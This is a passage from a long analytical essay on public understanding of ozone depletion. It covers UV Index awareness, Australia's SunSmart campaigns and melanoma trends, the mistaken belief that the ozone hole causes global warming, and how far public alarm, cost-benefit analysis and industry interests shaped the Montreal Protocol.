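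People who used the UV Index did not always use it as officials intended. When researchers interviewed 700 Americans in 1995, a quarter said they had used the index to choose the best time to tan. Kaiser and colleagues count this as using it for sun protection. Some may have been avoiding the strongest sunlight, but others were probably seeking it out.

Most of the studies were weak, and their questions differed so much that the reviewers could not measure a worldwide trend. But Swiss researchers repeated the same survey and found that 37 per cent of people knew of the index in 2002 and 38 per cent in 2008. A 2012 review had concluded that the index "has not been successful at improving sun protection practices" in the general population. Kaiser and colleagues found no reason to disagree, even though weather apps have made the index much easier to find.

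Understanding is also poor where awareness is high. ARPANSA (2026), the Australian government's radiation safety agency, publicised a YouGov survey in which 63 per cent of Australians were concerned about getting skin cancer, but only 16 per cent knew how to interpret the index and act on it. Teaching may help. In one study, 161 Australian university students checked the index more often after practical lessons on reading ultraviolet and weather forecasts. But the study had no control group, and few people will take such a lesson.

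### Changes in behaviour in Melbourne

The evidence that SunSmart worked is better but not conclusive. Borland, Hill and Noy (1990), in *Being SunSmart*, surveyed households before and after an early campaign. Many people already knew a sun-protection message, but far more recognised the slogan afterwards, and many reported taking extra precautions. A survey soon after a campaign can't show whether new habits last.

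*Implementation of the SunSmart program and population sun protection behaviour in Melbourne* (Tabbakh, Volkov and colleagues, 2019) used telephone interviews with 13,285 residents between 1987 and 2017. Interviewers asked what people had done the previous weekend between 11 am and 3 pm, when ultraviolet light is strongest. The researchers adjusted the results for weather and for people's age, sex and skin type. The figures for hats, sunscreen and shade include only people who had been outdoors.

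| Share of respondents, % | 1987–88 | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not like to get a suntan | 43.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Outdoors on Sunday in peak hours | 55.5 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| Wore a hat | 19.7 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Used sunscreen | 11.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Used a hat, sunscreen or shade | 39.3 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Sunburnt at the weekend | 11.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

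Most of the improvement came in the first decade. Sunburn fell by a third overall, much less than the rise in sunscreen use might suggest. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* gives the starting figure for using at least one form of protection as 29 per cent, but the original paper has 39.3 per cent. The lower figure makes the change look larger than it was.

The study had no control group, because the whole state was exposed to the campaign, and it had only one summer of data from before SunSmart. People may also have told interviewers what they thought they should have done. Americans increased their use of sun protection by a similar amount over the last two of these decades with very little public education, which suggests that some of the Australian change might have happened without the campaign. But sunburn did not fall in the United States. In both 2005 and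 2015, 34 per cent of adults there reported at least one burn in the previous year. The comparison is rough, since Americans had to remember a whole year and Australians only a weekend.

Stronger evidence comes from *Forty years of Slip! Slop! Slap!* (Walker, Maitland and colleagues, 2021), which reports that Australians protect themselves from the sun more when there is more skin-cancer advertising and less when it stops. A general trend towards healthier living would not explain this pattern. This pattern also means that campaigns have to continue to keep their effect, but Australia had gone more than a decade without a national one when the paper was written.

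Teenagers were the hardest to persuade. In a national survey in the summer of 2016–17, 26 per cent of Australian adolescents reported being sunburnt on summer weekends, no fewer than in 2003–04, and 38 per cent still preferred a tan. The survey was the last of its kind, because only 10 per cent of the people contacted took part and the organisers could no longer rely on telephone interviews. Australia therefore lost its best measure of whether the campaigns were working.

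### Melanoma rates and the return on spending

Melanoma has become less common among Australians under 40. Tabbakh and colleagues think SunSmart probably contributed, because people's behaviour changed most in the 1990s and melanoma appears about 20 years after the exposure that causes it.

The timing of the campaigns doesn't fit the decline perfectly, however. The decline began with people born around 1958, who turned 18 about five years before Slip! Slop! Slap! and were 30 when SunSmart started. Sun exposure in childhood and adolescence contributes most to skin cancer, so something else must have lowered the rate among the oldest of this group, unless protecting themselves as adults made an unusually large difference. Immigration by people whose skin puts them at lower risk may also explain part of the fall in the national rate. The campaigns are a more convincing explanation for the decline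 among Australians born in the 1980s and later, who grew up wearing hats at school.

Prevention looks like good value even if the campaigns deserve only part of the credit. Researchers have estimated that every dollar spent on it in Australia saves AU$3.20. Skin cancer cost the country AU$1.68 billion in 2018–19, and Walker and colleagues estimated that a properly funded national campaign would cost AU$20 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of that. A campaign that cut the cost of skin cancer by 2 per cent would pay for itself, although the savings would take decades to arrive. Tabbakh, Walker and most of their colleagues worked for Cancer Council Victoria, which runs SunSmart, so an independent estimate would be useful.

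### Why skin cancer rates rose

Ozone loss was far too small to explain the rise in skin cancer, but when the index reached the United States in 1994, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that scientists thought it might be the explanation. According to a World Health Organization guide, melanoma had been increasing by about 4 per cent a year in the United States since the early 1970s, a rate that would triple it in 28 years. The guide also cites models in which a 10 per cent loss of ozone adds 4,500 melanomas a year to a world total of about 132,000, an increase of 3.4 per cent. On those figures, a 10 per cent loss, three times the loss over Europe and North America, would have had less effect than one year of the existing trend. Even on the EPA's higher estimates from 1987, the actual loss would eventually add only 3 to 6 per cent.

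The World Health Organization attributes most of the rise in skin cancer to behaviour. From the 1970s, more people took beach holidays, spent their free time outdoors and considered a tan healthy. These habits can change a person's exposure far more than ozone depletion did. Indoor workers receive 10 to 20 per cent as much ultraviolet light in a year as outdoor workers. By the guide's estimate, better sun protection could prevent more than 70 per cent of skin cancers in Australia.

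Populations have also aged, and skin cancer is more common in older people. Doctors look for it more carefully than they used to, and Medical Xpress noted that better detection and record-keeping partly explained Australia's high figures. Detection also makes campaigns harder to evaluate, because a successful one may lead more people to get their moles checked, which raises the number of recorded cancers for a while.

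In May 2026 the American EPA and Australian radiation experts published a study that modelled the effect of ozone depletion on skin cancer and cataracts in both countries. They calculated how past and projected emissions changed the ozone layer, how much more ultraviolet light reached the ground as a result, and how many more people became ill. According to ARPANSA's *Ozone depletion has a small effect on sun related diseases* (2026), ozone loss has had a small effect on Australia's high rate of skin cancer compared with other ultraviolet-related factors. Open Forum's *Why do so many Australians get skin cancer?* explains that ozone-poor air from the Antarctic drifts over Tasmania, southern Victoria and southern New Zealand when the ozone hole breaks up, but that this happens in spring, when most people there are still wearing warm clothes.

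The effect might not have stayed small without the Montreal Protocol. By the upper estimate, sunburning light would have been 20 per cent stronger by 2020, so an index of 8 on a summer day would have been 9.6.

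## Checking what the public understood

People could switch deodorants or put on a hat without understanding ozone depletion. A survey can measure whether people have heard of a hazard, worry about it, know its cause and know what would reduce it, and the four results can differ widely. A shopper in 1990 might have heard of the ozone hole and been frightened by it, but blamed it on car exhaust and tried to help by recycling newspapers. A pollster who asked only about worry would have missed both mistakes.

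### Awareness and worry

Ozone depletion was not among the environmental concerns Americans named in polls in 1983, 1984 and 1985, according to Kasperson in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*. Air pollution came first, followed by water pollution and by radioactive and toxic waste. The result shows how far the subject had faded since the aerosol ban, although people had to name problems unprompted, and someone who had given up CFC hairspray in 1975 might still have expressed concern if an interviewer had mentioned ozone.

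In a Roper poll of December 1987 and January 1988, soon after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, 47 per cent of Americans called the destruction of the ozone layer very serious. Fewer said so of acid rain (36 per cent) or the greenhouse effect (33 per cent), and unusually many said they did not know. Concern had probably grown since 1985, but these polls cannot show by how much, because it is easier to call a named hazard serious than to think of it unprompted. By 1992, 94 per cent of Americans had heard of the problem, according to an unnamed poll cited by Reason.

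The polling company Gallup used a standard question to measure worry. Interviewers read out a list of environmental problems, including "damage to the earth's ozone layer", and people said whether they personally worried about each one a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. The table gives the share who answered "a great deal", with the Roper result for comparison.

| Date | Ozone layer, % | Greenhouse effect or global warming, % | Difference |
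|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1987–88 (Roper, "very serious") | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| 1989 | 51 | 35 | 16 |
| 1997 (a different pollster) | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| April 1999 | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| April 2000 | 49 | 40 | 9 |

The figures for 1989 and 1997 come from a review of polls led by John Immerwahr and reported by the environmental news site Grist. Immerwahr thought worry had fallen because people were frustrated and no longer expected solutions. If so, they were mistaken about ozone, since developed countries had already stopped making nearly all CFCs. Worry about ozone and about global warming each fell by 11 points, although governments had done far more about ozone. If many people had heard of the phase-out and found it reassuring, worry about ozone should have fallen more than worry about global warming.

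By 2000, public worry about ozone depletion was almost back to its 1989 level. This was understandable, because the Antarctic hole was still about as large as it had ever been. But worry about most environmental problems rose that year, according to Gallup (2000). Worry had also risen across environmental problems between 1987 and 1989, in Cambridge Reports polls that Kasperson describes. A campaigner who looked only at the ozone figures could easily have mistaken a general rise in worry for the effect of a campaign.

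### Knowledge of causes and remedies

People could answer Gallup's question without knowing what a CFC was. The evidence on what people knew about the causes of ozone loss is thinner and less direct. The Oceanography Society published a comment on readers who wondered why changes over Antarctica mattered when ozone in Los Angeles had exceeded national standards for years. These readers had confused ground-level ozone with the ozone layer. Others asked a better question: why should people fear levels of UV-B that were already normal in the tropics?

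American aerosol emissions fell before the 1978 ban, which suggests that many shoppers knew that avoiding aerosols would help. Public knowledge was less consistent on more complicated matters, such as McDonald's phase-out of CFCs in its packaging.

### Ungar's explanation

Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, tried to explain why people had grasped ozone depletion better than climate change. His paper *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) starts from the paradox that as specialists learn more, everyone else becomes ignorant of a larger share of what is known. Most people reasonably ignore most science, so they need some reason to learn about a particular problem.

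Ungar argues that ozone depletion came with a bridging metaphor, an image from popular culture that helps people grasp a scientific claim. In this case, the ozone layer was a shield with a hole in it. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* compares the layer to the shields of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*. A viewer who had watched those shields fail already knew the consequences, and could substitute ultraviolet rays for enemy fire without learning any chemistry.

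Ozone depletion also became what Ungar calls a hot crisis, a problem that people feel as an immediate, concrete danger in their daily lives. People associated it with skin cancer and with the spray cans in their bathrooms. Events such as the discovery of the hole, the expeditions and the treaty also came in quick succession and gave people something to talk about. Climate change had fewer of these advantages, though the American drought of 1988 briefly made it feel urgent.

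Others who followed the ozone debate have given similar explanations. Susan Solomon, for example, said "people understood the message" about skin cancer, according to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*.

### Testing the explanation

Ungar compared two cases whose outcomes he already knew. Ozone depletion and climate change differ in so many ways that almost any explanation of why one got more attention will fit, and comparing only two cases can't show how much each difference mattered. In The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap also credits the computer maps and the threat of skin cancer, but the article adds that DuPont had substitutes within reach and that nobody had to change how they lived. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?*, points out that only a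 few companies made CFCs.

The claim about metaphors is the hardest to test. Climate change has had plenty of them, and Vice lists greenhouses, blankets, time bombs, loaded dice and a frog in boiling water. A greenhouse is at least as familiar as a starship's shield. If a metaphor counts as "bridging" only once the public has responded to it, the theory cannot be disproved. In a fair test, researchers would choose a hazard nobody had heard of, describe it with a metaphor to one randomly chosen group and in plain words to another, and compare what each group understood.

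The claim about events has better support. Ungar (1992) made a version of it before he published his comparison with ozone. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* argued that scientists' warnings about warming got little public attention until the 1988 drought, and that interest faded as the drought did. The timing of concern about ozone also fits the claim. Writers had called the ozone layer a shield since the 1970s, yet Americans did not mention it from 1983 to 1985, when little was happening. By the end of 1987, after the Antarctic discovery and the treaty talks, nearly half considered its destruction very serious. The metaphor cannot explain that change, because it was available throughout.

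Gallup's list of hazards allows a comparison of more than two cases, and some of the results fit Ungar's explanation poorly. In 1989, 42 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about the loss of tropical rainforests, compared with 51 per cent for the ozone layer. By 2000 the figures were 51 per cent for rainforests and 49 per cent for ozone. Few Americans faced any direct danger from logging in the Amazon, so a hazard can worry people without being a hot crisis. Water pollution worried more people than either, but it is a weaker counterexample because people can often see or smell it. Worry is only part of what Ungar set out to explain, though, and the poll did not measure whether people understood ozone better than rainforests.

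In a later, more modest account, *Public scares*, Ungar (2009) accepts that luck and timing can be critical and that nothing guarantees attention. He adds that a problem does better if it belongs to a group of related problems that already preoccupies the public, as security problems did in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. This is sensible, but allowing for luck makes the theory harder to refute. Campaigners can use it as a list of things worth trying, but not to predict which hazard will attract public attention.

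### The hole that lets in heat

Many people came to believe, wrongly, that the ozone hole causes global warming by letting in extra heat. *Misconception Monday*, from NCSE, an American group that promotes science teaching, gives a common version, in which chemicals from hairspray and foam cups make the hole and heat comes in through it. Researchers call a set of causal beliefs like this a mental model. This one is simple and coherent, and it follows naturally from the word "hole". But the extra UV-B that comes through carries only a small part of the sun's energy. If the hole were heating the planet, the strongest warming should be in Antarctica in spring, but the Arctic has warmed fastest.

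Ozone depletion and global warming are in fact linked. CFCs are greenhouse gases, and by 2005 they were adding about 0.34 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth's surface, according to *Ozone depletion and global warming* (Schmidt, 2005). But ozone is a greenhouse gas too, so losing some of it cooled the planet slightly, by about 0.15 watts per square metre, which is the opposite of what most people who connect the two problems believe. The net result was a warming of 0.19 watts, small compared with the effect of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide also affects ozone, because it warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, which speeds up many of the reactions that destroy ozone.

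Researchers noticed the confusion as soon as they began asking people about climate change. For *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* (1990), Willett Kempton interviewed Americans from varied backgrounds. Most had heard of the greenhouse effect, but they fitted it into what they already knew about ozone depletion, ordinary air pollution and the weather they had experienced. Kempton, James Boster and Jennifer Hartley extended this research in their book *Environmental Values in American Culture* (1995). Bostrom and colleagues found the same confusion in their interviews for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994). Aלfollow-up paper with the same title (Read, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) describes a questionnaire given to two groups of well-educated people. Even they had little idea that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any serious warming.

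Meira Cartea thinks much of this confusion arose because ozone depletion became widely known about a decade before climate change did, and people use what they already know to understand something new. In Spain, many people still named cancer as the main health threat from climate change, which makes sense only if they were thinking of ozone depletion.

Officials and reporters also encouraged the mistake by presenting ozone depletion and global warming together, as EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986) did. Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers found in *The media and public understanding of climate change* that British news stories often mentioned the two problems together but rarely explained the greenhouse effect. In March 2002, for example, ITV News described a satellite that would study "things like the hole in the ozone layer and global warming". The sentence was accurate, but people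 who often hear the two problems mentioned together may assume that one causes the other.

Later surveys asked about the belief in different ways.

| Year | Country | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Spain | Whether climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole | 59% said completely or probably true |
| 2002 | Britain | How greenhouse gases affect the climate | "By thinning the ozone layer" beat the correct answer by more than three to one |
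| 2010 | United States | Whether the hole contributes to climate change | 73% said at least a little |
| 2013 | Spain | The same as in 2000 | 71.1% said completely or probably true |
| 2016–17 | United States | Open questions about climate change | Nearly a third of 77 people mentioned ozone depletion |

Meira Cartea says in his summary that eight in ten Spaniards hold the belief, but the highest figure in his text is 71.1 per cent. Different organisations carried out the Spanish surveys, so the rise since 2000 may be smaller than it looks. The American figure for 2010 comes from a Yale survey by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, reported in Carbon Brief's *75 per cent of Americans want to see climate change taught*. "At least a little" is a low threshold, and someone might have chosen it because they knew that CFCs trap heat.

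People are far more likely to mistakenly agree that ozone depletion causes warming than to say so unprompted. *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 repeat of the 1992 questionnaire with similarly well-educated people, few of whom mentioned ozone depletion as a cause of warming. This is consistent with the 73 per cent in the Yale survey, because many people no longer think of the ozone hole when asked about the climate but will accept the connection if an interviewer suggests it.

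*Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong* (Fleming, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 27-year-old man, interviewed in 2016–17, who thought that air pollution weakened the ozone layer, so that ultraviolet rays had more effect and raised temperatures. He called this the greenhouse effect. Other interviewees thought that climate change was damaging the ozone layer. Only one person who mentioned ozone depletion, a 29-year-old woman, recognised the mistake, and she correctly added that a thinner ozone layer would reduce warming.

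Education helps, but less than one might expect. In the British surveys, only 24 per cent of people with a science qualification chose the right explanation of the greenhouse effect. Graduates aged 18 to 25 did best. Of them, 37 per cent chose correctly, probably because schools had recently begun to teach the subject.

### The belief that it was a false alarm

Another mistake is to think that ozone depletion was never serious, or that it went away by itself. Some people dismissed it from the start. The Oceanography Society complained about a *Houston Chronicle* article whose headline accused the "ozone hole crowd" of peddling hot air. By the late 1990s, opponents of climate policy were using ozone as a precedent. *Doomsday Déjà Vu* (Lieberman, 1998), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, drew lessons from ozone for global warming, which it called an "alleged environmental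 problem".

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that governments had banned some CFCs because "we thought" they caused much of the problem, and that the ozone hole was now back. But scientists had expected the hole to keep forming every spring for decades after the ban, so its return is almost no evidence about whether CFCs were to blame.

These are the views of committed opponents, so they don't show how many people agreed. Gallup found in 2000 that 78 per cent of Americans still worried about the ozone layer a great deal or a fair amount, and only 7 per cent did not worry at all. Few Americans can have been sure then that ozone depletion was a false alarm.

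It is easier now to doubt that ozone depletion was dangerous, because successful prevention removes the most obvious evidence of danger. A sceptic can read a flat graph of ultraviolet light as evidence that there was never a threat, while an atmospheric chemist can read it as evidence that prevention worked.

The slow recovery of Antarctic ozone supports the chemist, but explaining why takes several steps, and nobody can photograph the damage the treaty prevented. People who warn of a hazard can make that explanation easier for their successors by publishing, before anyone acts, what they expect to happen with and without controls.

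The mistaken belief that the ozone hole causes global warming could make the false-alarm belief worse. Someone who holds it and hears that the hole is closing may conclude that warming is nearly over too.

### Whether support required understanding

Accurate understanding arguably did not matter much for ozone. Shoppers only needed to know which cans were free of CFCs. Voters who wrongly believed that the ozone hole was melting the ice caps would still have supported the right treaty, because the remedy was the same whatever harm the hole did. Hargreaves and colleagues raise a similar argument about climate change, that people who group it with ozone depletion are right that industry caused both, even if they get the mechanism wrong.

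Fleming and colleagues found that people who make this mistake can be more supportive of action. In a survey of 1,820 Americans, they scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (completely wrong). People who were one point more wrong about the ozone hole were about 4 per cent more likely to be concerned about climate change and 2 per cent more likely to support cutting carbon emissions, though the second difference could be chance. Liberals made this kind of mistake more often than others. Fleming and colleagues warn that correcting such beliefs might weaken support for climate policy.

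But their results also give a reason to want people to understand climate change. People who were one point further from the truth on general questions about it were about 31 per cent less likely to be concerned and 8 per cent less likely to support cuts. Support was linked much more strongly to accurate knowledge than to the ozone mistake. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the concern came first, since people who already care about the environment may learn more about it and also blame every environmental problem for the warming. Still, the results give teachers little reason to leave the mistake uncorrected.

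Accurate understanding matters mainly because people need it to choose a remedy. While shops still sold CFC sprays, people could help close the ozone hole by giving them up. But someone who thinks the hole causes climate change may believe that giving up sprays is enough to stop it, and not connect it with burning coal, oil and gas, which causes most of the warming.

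## Judging whether public alarm produced the treaty

People worried about the ozone hole and the controls in the Montreal Protocol followed, but governments had other reasons to agree, and they had started work on a treaty before anyone outside a few research groups knew about the hole. In the popular account, governments acted because the hole frightened the public. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives a version of this account, saying that the discovery spurred governments on from the Vienna Convention to real controls two years later. Campaigners who hope to win controls on another hazard by alarming the public need to know how much alarm contributed to this treaty.

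### Rival explanations

Susan Solomon argues that people solve environmental problems that are personal, perceptible and practical. Skin cancer made ozone loss personal, the satellite maps made it perceptible, and the prospect of replacing CFCs made it practical to solve. Only the first two conditions have much to do with alarm, so even this account, which gives the public a large role, depends partly on the chemistry and cost of replacing CFCs.

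The political scientist Karen Litfin put more weight on how people interpret evidence. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of her book on the treaty, she thought that experts gained influence by persuading others, and that this depended on competing ways of framing the problem. On this view, the hole could matter without proving anything about CFCs, because it changed which arguments seemed reasonable. A delegate who wanted to wait for better evidence sounded prudent in 1984, but less so after scientists found a huge ozone loss that nobody had predicted.

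Peter Haas, another political scientist, credited an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and carry it into government. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, also stressed the international scientific assessments. But *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that Parson thought the most important cause of the 50 per cent cut was a group of American officials who held to an extreme position for months.

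Sunstein, an American legal scholar, offers the simpler explanation that the United States pressed for the treaty because its officials expected Americans to gain far more than they would pay. He draws on the economist Scott Barrett, who found that controls would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. A related explanation is that American chemical companies came to expect a profit from replacing CFCs, provided their foreign competitors had to replace them too.

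If public alarm was the main cause, the important decisions should have come after people saw pictures of the ozone hole, and countries where people saw the same pictures should have behaved similarly. If costs or company interests mattered more, governments should have divided according to what they stood to lose.

### Decisions made before the picture

The treaty's deadline was older than the news of the hole, as the dates show.

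| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Congress authorises the EPA to regulate substances that may harm the ozone layer |
| 1981 | The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) begins working towards an agreement |
| 1983 | The United States starts to support international controls |
| March 1985 | The Vienna conference sets 1987 as the target for a binding protocol |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic loss |
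| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints the satellite map |
| September 1986 | An American industry coalition accepts international controls |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations open in Geneva |
| June 1987 | Reagan approves the American position |
| September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol |

The 1983 proposals came from the Toronto Group, whose members were Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, with the United States joining later. The group wanted a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays, according to a history by the Canadian scientists Wardle, Kerr and colleagues (1997). The Vienna conference did not adopt the ban, but a separate resolution authorised UNEP to negotiate a binding protocol by 1987. The United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment, and European industry opposed it. *Ozone Diplomacy*, a student paper that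 draws on a negotiator's memoir, says it passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands and pressure from Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director.

The ozone hole therefore cannot explain why governments were negotiating in 1987, but it might explain why they agreed on more than a ban on spray cans. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its own aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. By early 1987 it proposed to phase down CFCs by 95 per cent.

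Several other things had changed in the meantime. In 1985 American negotiators began to cite a theory that ozone might suddenly collapse, and European leaders called this "scare-mongering". About 150 scientists then completed a three-volume international assessment, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses. The EPA also faced a 1987 deadline, which the Natural Resources Defense Council had won by suing it. We cannot tell from the dates how much each of these contributed.

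The chemical industry changed its position after the map appeared, but the change is hard to attribute to a public outcry. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies, accepted international controls in September 1986, and DuPont followed soon after, both months before American news coverage reached its peaks. The companies were probably reacting to the assessment, the progress of the talks and the threat of American rules.

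### What the negotiators said about the hole

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the treaty rested on scientific theories rather than proven facts. In his written testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, he said that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels.

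Benedick said he insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it. Robert Watson feared that using the ozone hole as proof could backfire if its cause turned out to be natural.

Benedick was there, but he was recalling events from 18 years earlier and had some reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. He also got some details wrong, repeating the story that satellite computers had automatically rejected the low readings and saying that the British had used balloons at Halley Bay. His account of the science is more reliable, because the NASA flights that established the cause of the ozone hole were still under way when the treaty was agreed.

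Bhartia and McPeters reach a similar conclusion. They write that the ozone hole arguably did not directly influence the treaty's signing in 1987, although it greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. Their view carries some weight because they worked on the maps that made the hole famous and might have been expected to claim more influence for them. But they are atmospheric scientists, not historians of the talks, and "directly" leaves open the possibility that the hole had an indirect influence.

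Delegates could agree not to rely on the ozone hole and still be affected by it. Watson made sure European politicians saw the maps. Wardle and colleagues think the hole raised questions about existing theories rather than confirming them, but convinced opinion leaders and the public that something serious was happening and that precautions were necessary. This is close to Litfin's explanation, which is hard to test because people rarely record an influence they have agreed to leave out of the argument. The testimony is good evidence that the hole was not part of the official case for the treaty, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

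### The American cost-benefit figures

In the spring of 1987, the case for a strong treaty faced a greater threat in Washington than in Geneva. In February, Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow on the staff of the Domestic Policy Council, had asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He warned that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party, according to the National Security Archive.

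The Council of Economic Advisers was an unlikely source of help. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its notes for the June meeting with Reagan, it admitted it had been sceptical at first and complained that environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried 'wolf'". Examining the data had changed its mind, and the first danger it listed was "a large number of avoidable deaths from skin cancer".

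The calculation is in Thomas Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987). Moore started with the 992,900 American deaths that the EPA expected a freeze and a 20 per cent cut to prevent. He put a standard economic value on each life saved and discounted deaths further in the future. The benefit came to $1,328 billion, about 100 times the cost, which he estimated at no more than $13 billion. He valued the lives saved by a further 30 per cent cut at $106 billion, and thought this cut also appeared justified, though by a much smaller margin.

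The conclusion did not depend on the exact number of deaths. Moore's benefit comes to about $1.34 million for each death prevented. At that value, the freeze and the 20 per cent cut would have paid for themselves by preventing about 9,700 deaths, or 1 per cent of the EPA's estimate. Even if critics had shown that the EPA had exaggerated the deaths tenfold, the treaty would still have seemed well worth its cost.

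Later estimates give very different ratios, all favourable. The table includes two from the EPA and a rough global one that Sunstein bases on a 1997 Canadian study.

| Estimate | Benefits, $ billion | Costs, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, May 1987: freeze and 20% cut, United States | 1,328 | up to 13 | about 100 to 1 |
| EPA: full treaty, United States | 3,575 | 21 | 170 to 1 |
| EPA: the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 65 to 1 |
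| Canadian study: whole world, 1987–2060 | 1,131 | 235 | about 5 to 1 |

The global ratio is lower partly because the study stops at 2060, while the EPA counted deaths up to 2165. The EPA also assumed that the treaty would prevent about 4.8 million American deaths from skin cancer, more than four times Moore's total for the same 50 per cent cut.

Moore's memorandum is better evidence of what persuaded the cabinet than the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), because it reached officials before they decided. The EPA finished its analysis in August 1988, eleven months after the treaty. The analysis still helps to explain why the United States wanted other countries to join. Without controls, the EPA expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the loss would still be 49 per cent, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. With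 the treaty, it would be 1.2 per cent.

Moore counted only prevented skin-cancer deaths as benefits, leaving out non-fatal cancers, cataracts, crops and fisheries. If scientists had described ozone loss only as a threat to plankton, he would have had almost no benefits to weigh against the cost. Solomon's and Sunstein's explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. Skin cancer frightened voters, but economists could also count the deaths it caused, and that count could persuade an official who distrusted environmentalists and ignored public opinion.

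Benedick called the study a "major break" in the debate. Sunstein goes further and says it resolved the disagreement, but the cabinet committee met five days after Moore's memorandum and failed to agree, and Hodel's side kept fighting for another month. Daniel Magraw, replying to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and said Sunstein had played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. The first objection is less damaging here because even an unreliable calculation could help explain the treaty if officials believed it, and Moore's colleagues apparently did.

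### Reagan's decision and his skin cancer

On 18 June 1987, after hearing both sides, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, including the further 30 per cent cut. His choices surprised even insiders, and the National Security Archive calls what happened in those six days "something of a mystery".

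Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and one popular explanation for his decision, which some scholars have raised as speculation, is that this affected his interest in the treaty. The idea is plausible, because he had had the disease and the economists' notes put it first among the dangers. But the 1987 operation was at the end of July, about five weeks after his decision, so only the 1985 operation could have influenced it. His diary entries on ozone for 18 June and 18 September do not mention his own illness.

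Other explanations for Reagan's support fit just as well. Eli Lehrer, the head of a Washington think tank, suggested that Reagan simply loved nature, according to R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could*. George Shultz, then secretary of state, later wrote that Reagan saw the treaty as an insurance policy in case the worried scientists were right. Benedick credited Shultz, who had pressed for a decision behind the scenes. Without a record of Reagan's reasons, the idea that his skin cancer led him to support the treaty remains a hypothesis.

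Public opinion may have had its clearest effect on the treaty in these weeks. Newspapers had been mocking Hodel's reported advice about hats and sunglasses since the end of May, and the Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan for a freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent and the eventual elimination of the chemicals. Benedick told the Senate committee that the ridicule and backlash eventually led to Reagan's personal decision. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* says that Herblock's cartoon probably helped. Reagan was also politically weak while hearings on the Iran-Contra arms scandal dominated the news, and he may not have wanted another embarrassing fight.

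If so, the public helped more by laughing at Interior Secretary Donald Hodel than by fearing the ozone hole. The White House also deliberately did not publicise Reagan's decision, and staff wanted the negotiators to report back through classified channels. A president yielding to popular demand would normally want the public to know, though Benedick thought the secrecy was meant to spare Hodel's side further embarrassment.

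### Why Britain and France resisted

British scientists discovered the hole, but their government was among the main opponents of strict controls. At the start of the negotiations, the European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, wanted to wait and learn more, while the United States, Canada, Finland, New Zealand and Norway wanted strict controls. Politicians in all these countries could see the same maps, so the maps alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

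Company interests explain much of the European Community's position. The Community relied heavily on data and arguments from its large producers, including ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Benedick told the Senate committee that company executives often served on official delegations, and that his team had once come across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. Banning CFCs in spray cans would also have cost Britain much more than the United States, which had banned them years earlier.

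The contrast is harder to explain by comparing national costs and benefits. Britons also get skin cancer, so a calculation like Moore's would presumably have favoured a treaty for Britain. Sunstein allows that the European governments may have misjudged their own interests. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory less useful for prediction. If governments act on what they believe their interests to be, the theory also has to explain why one government relied on economists and another on ICI.

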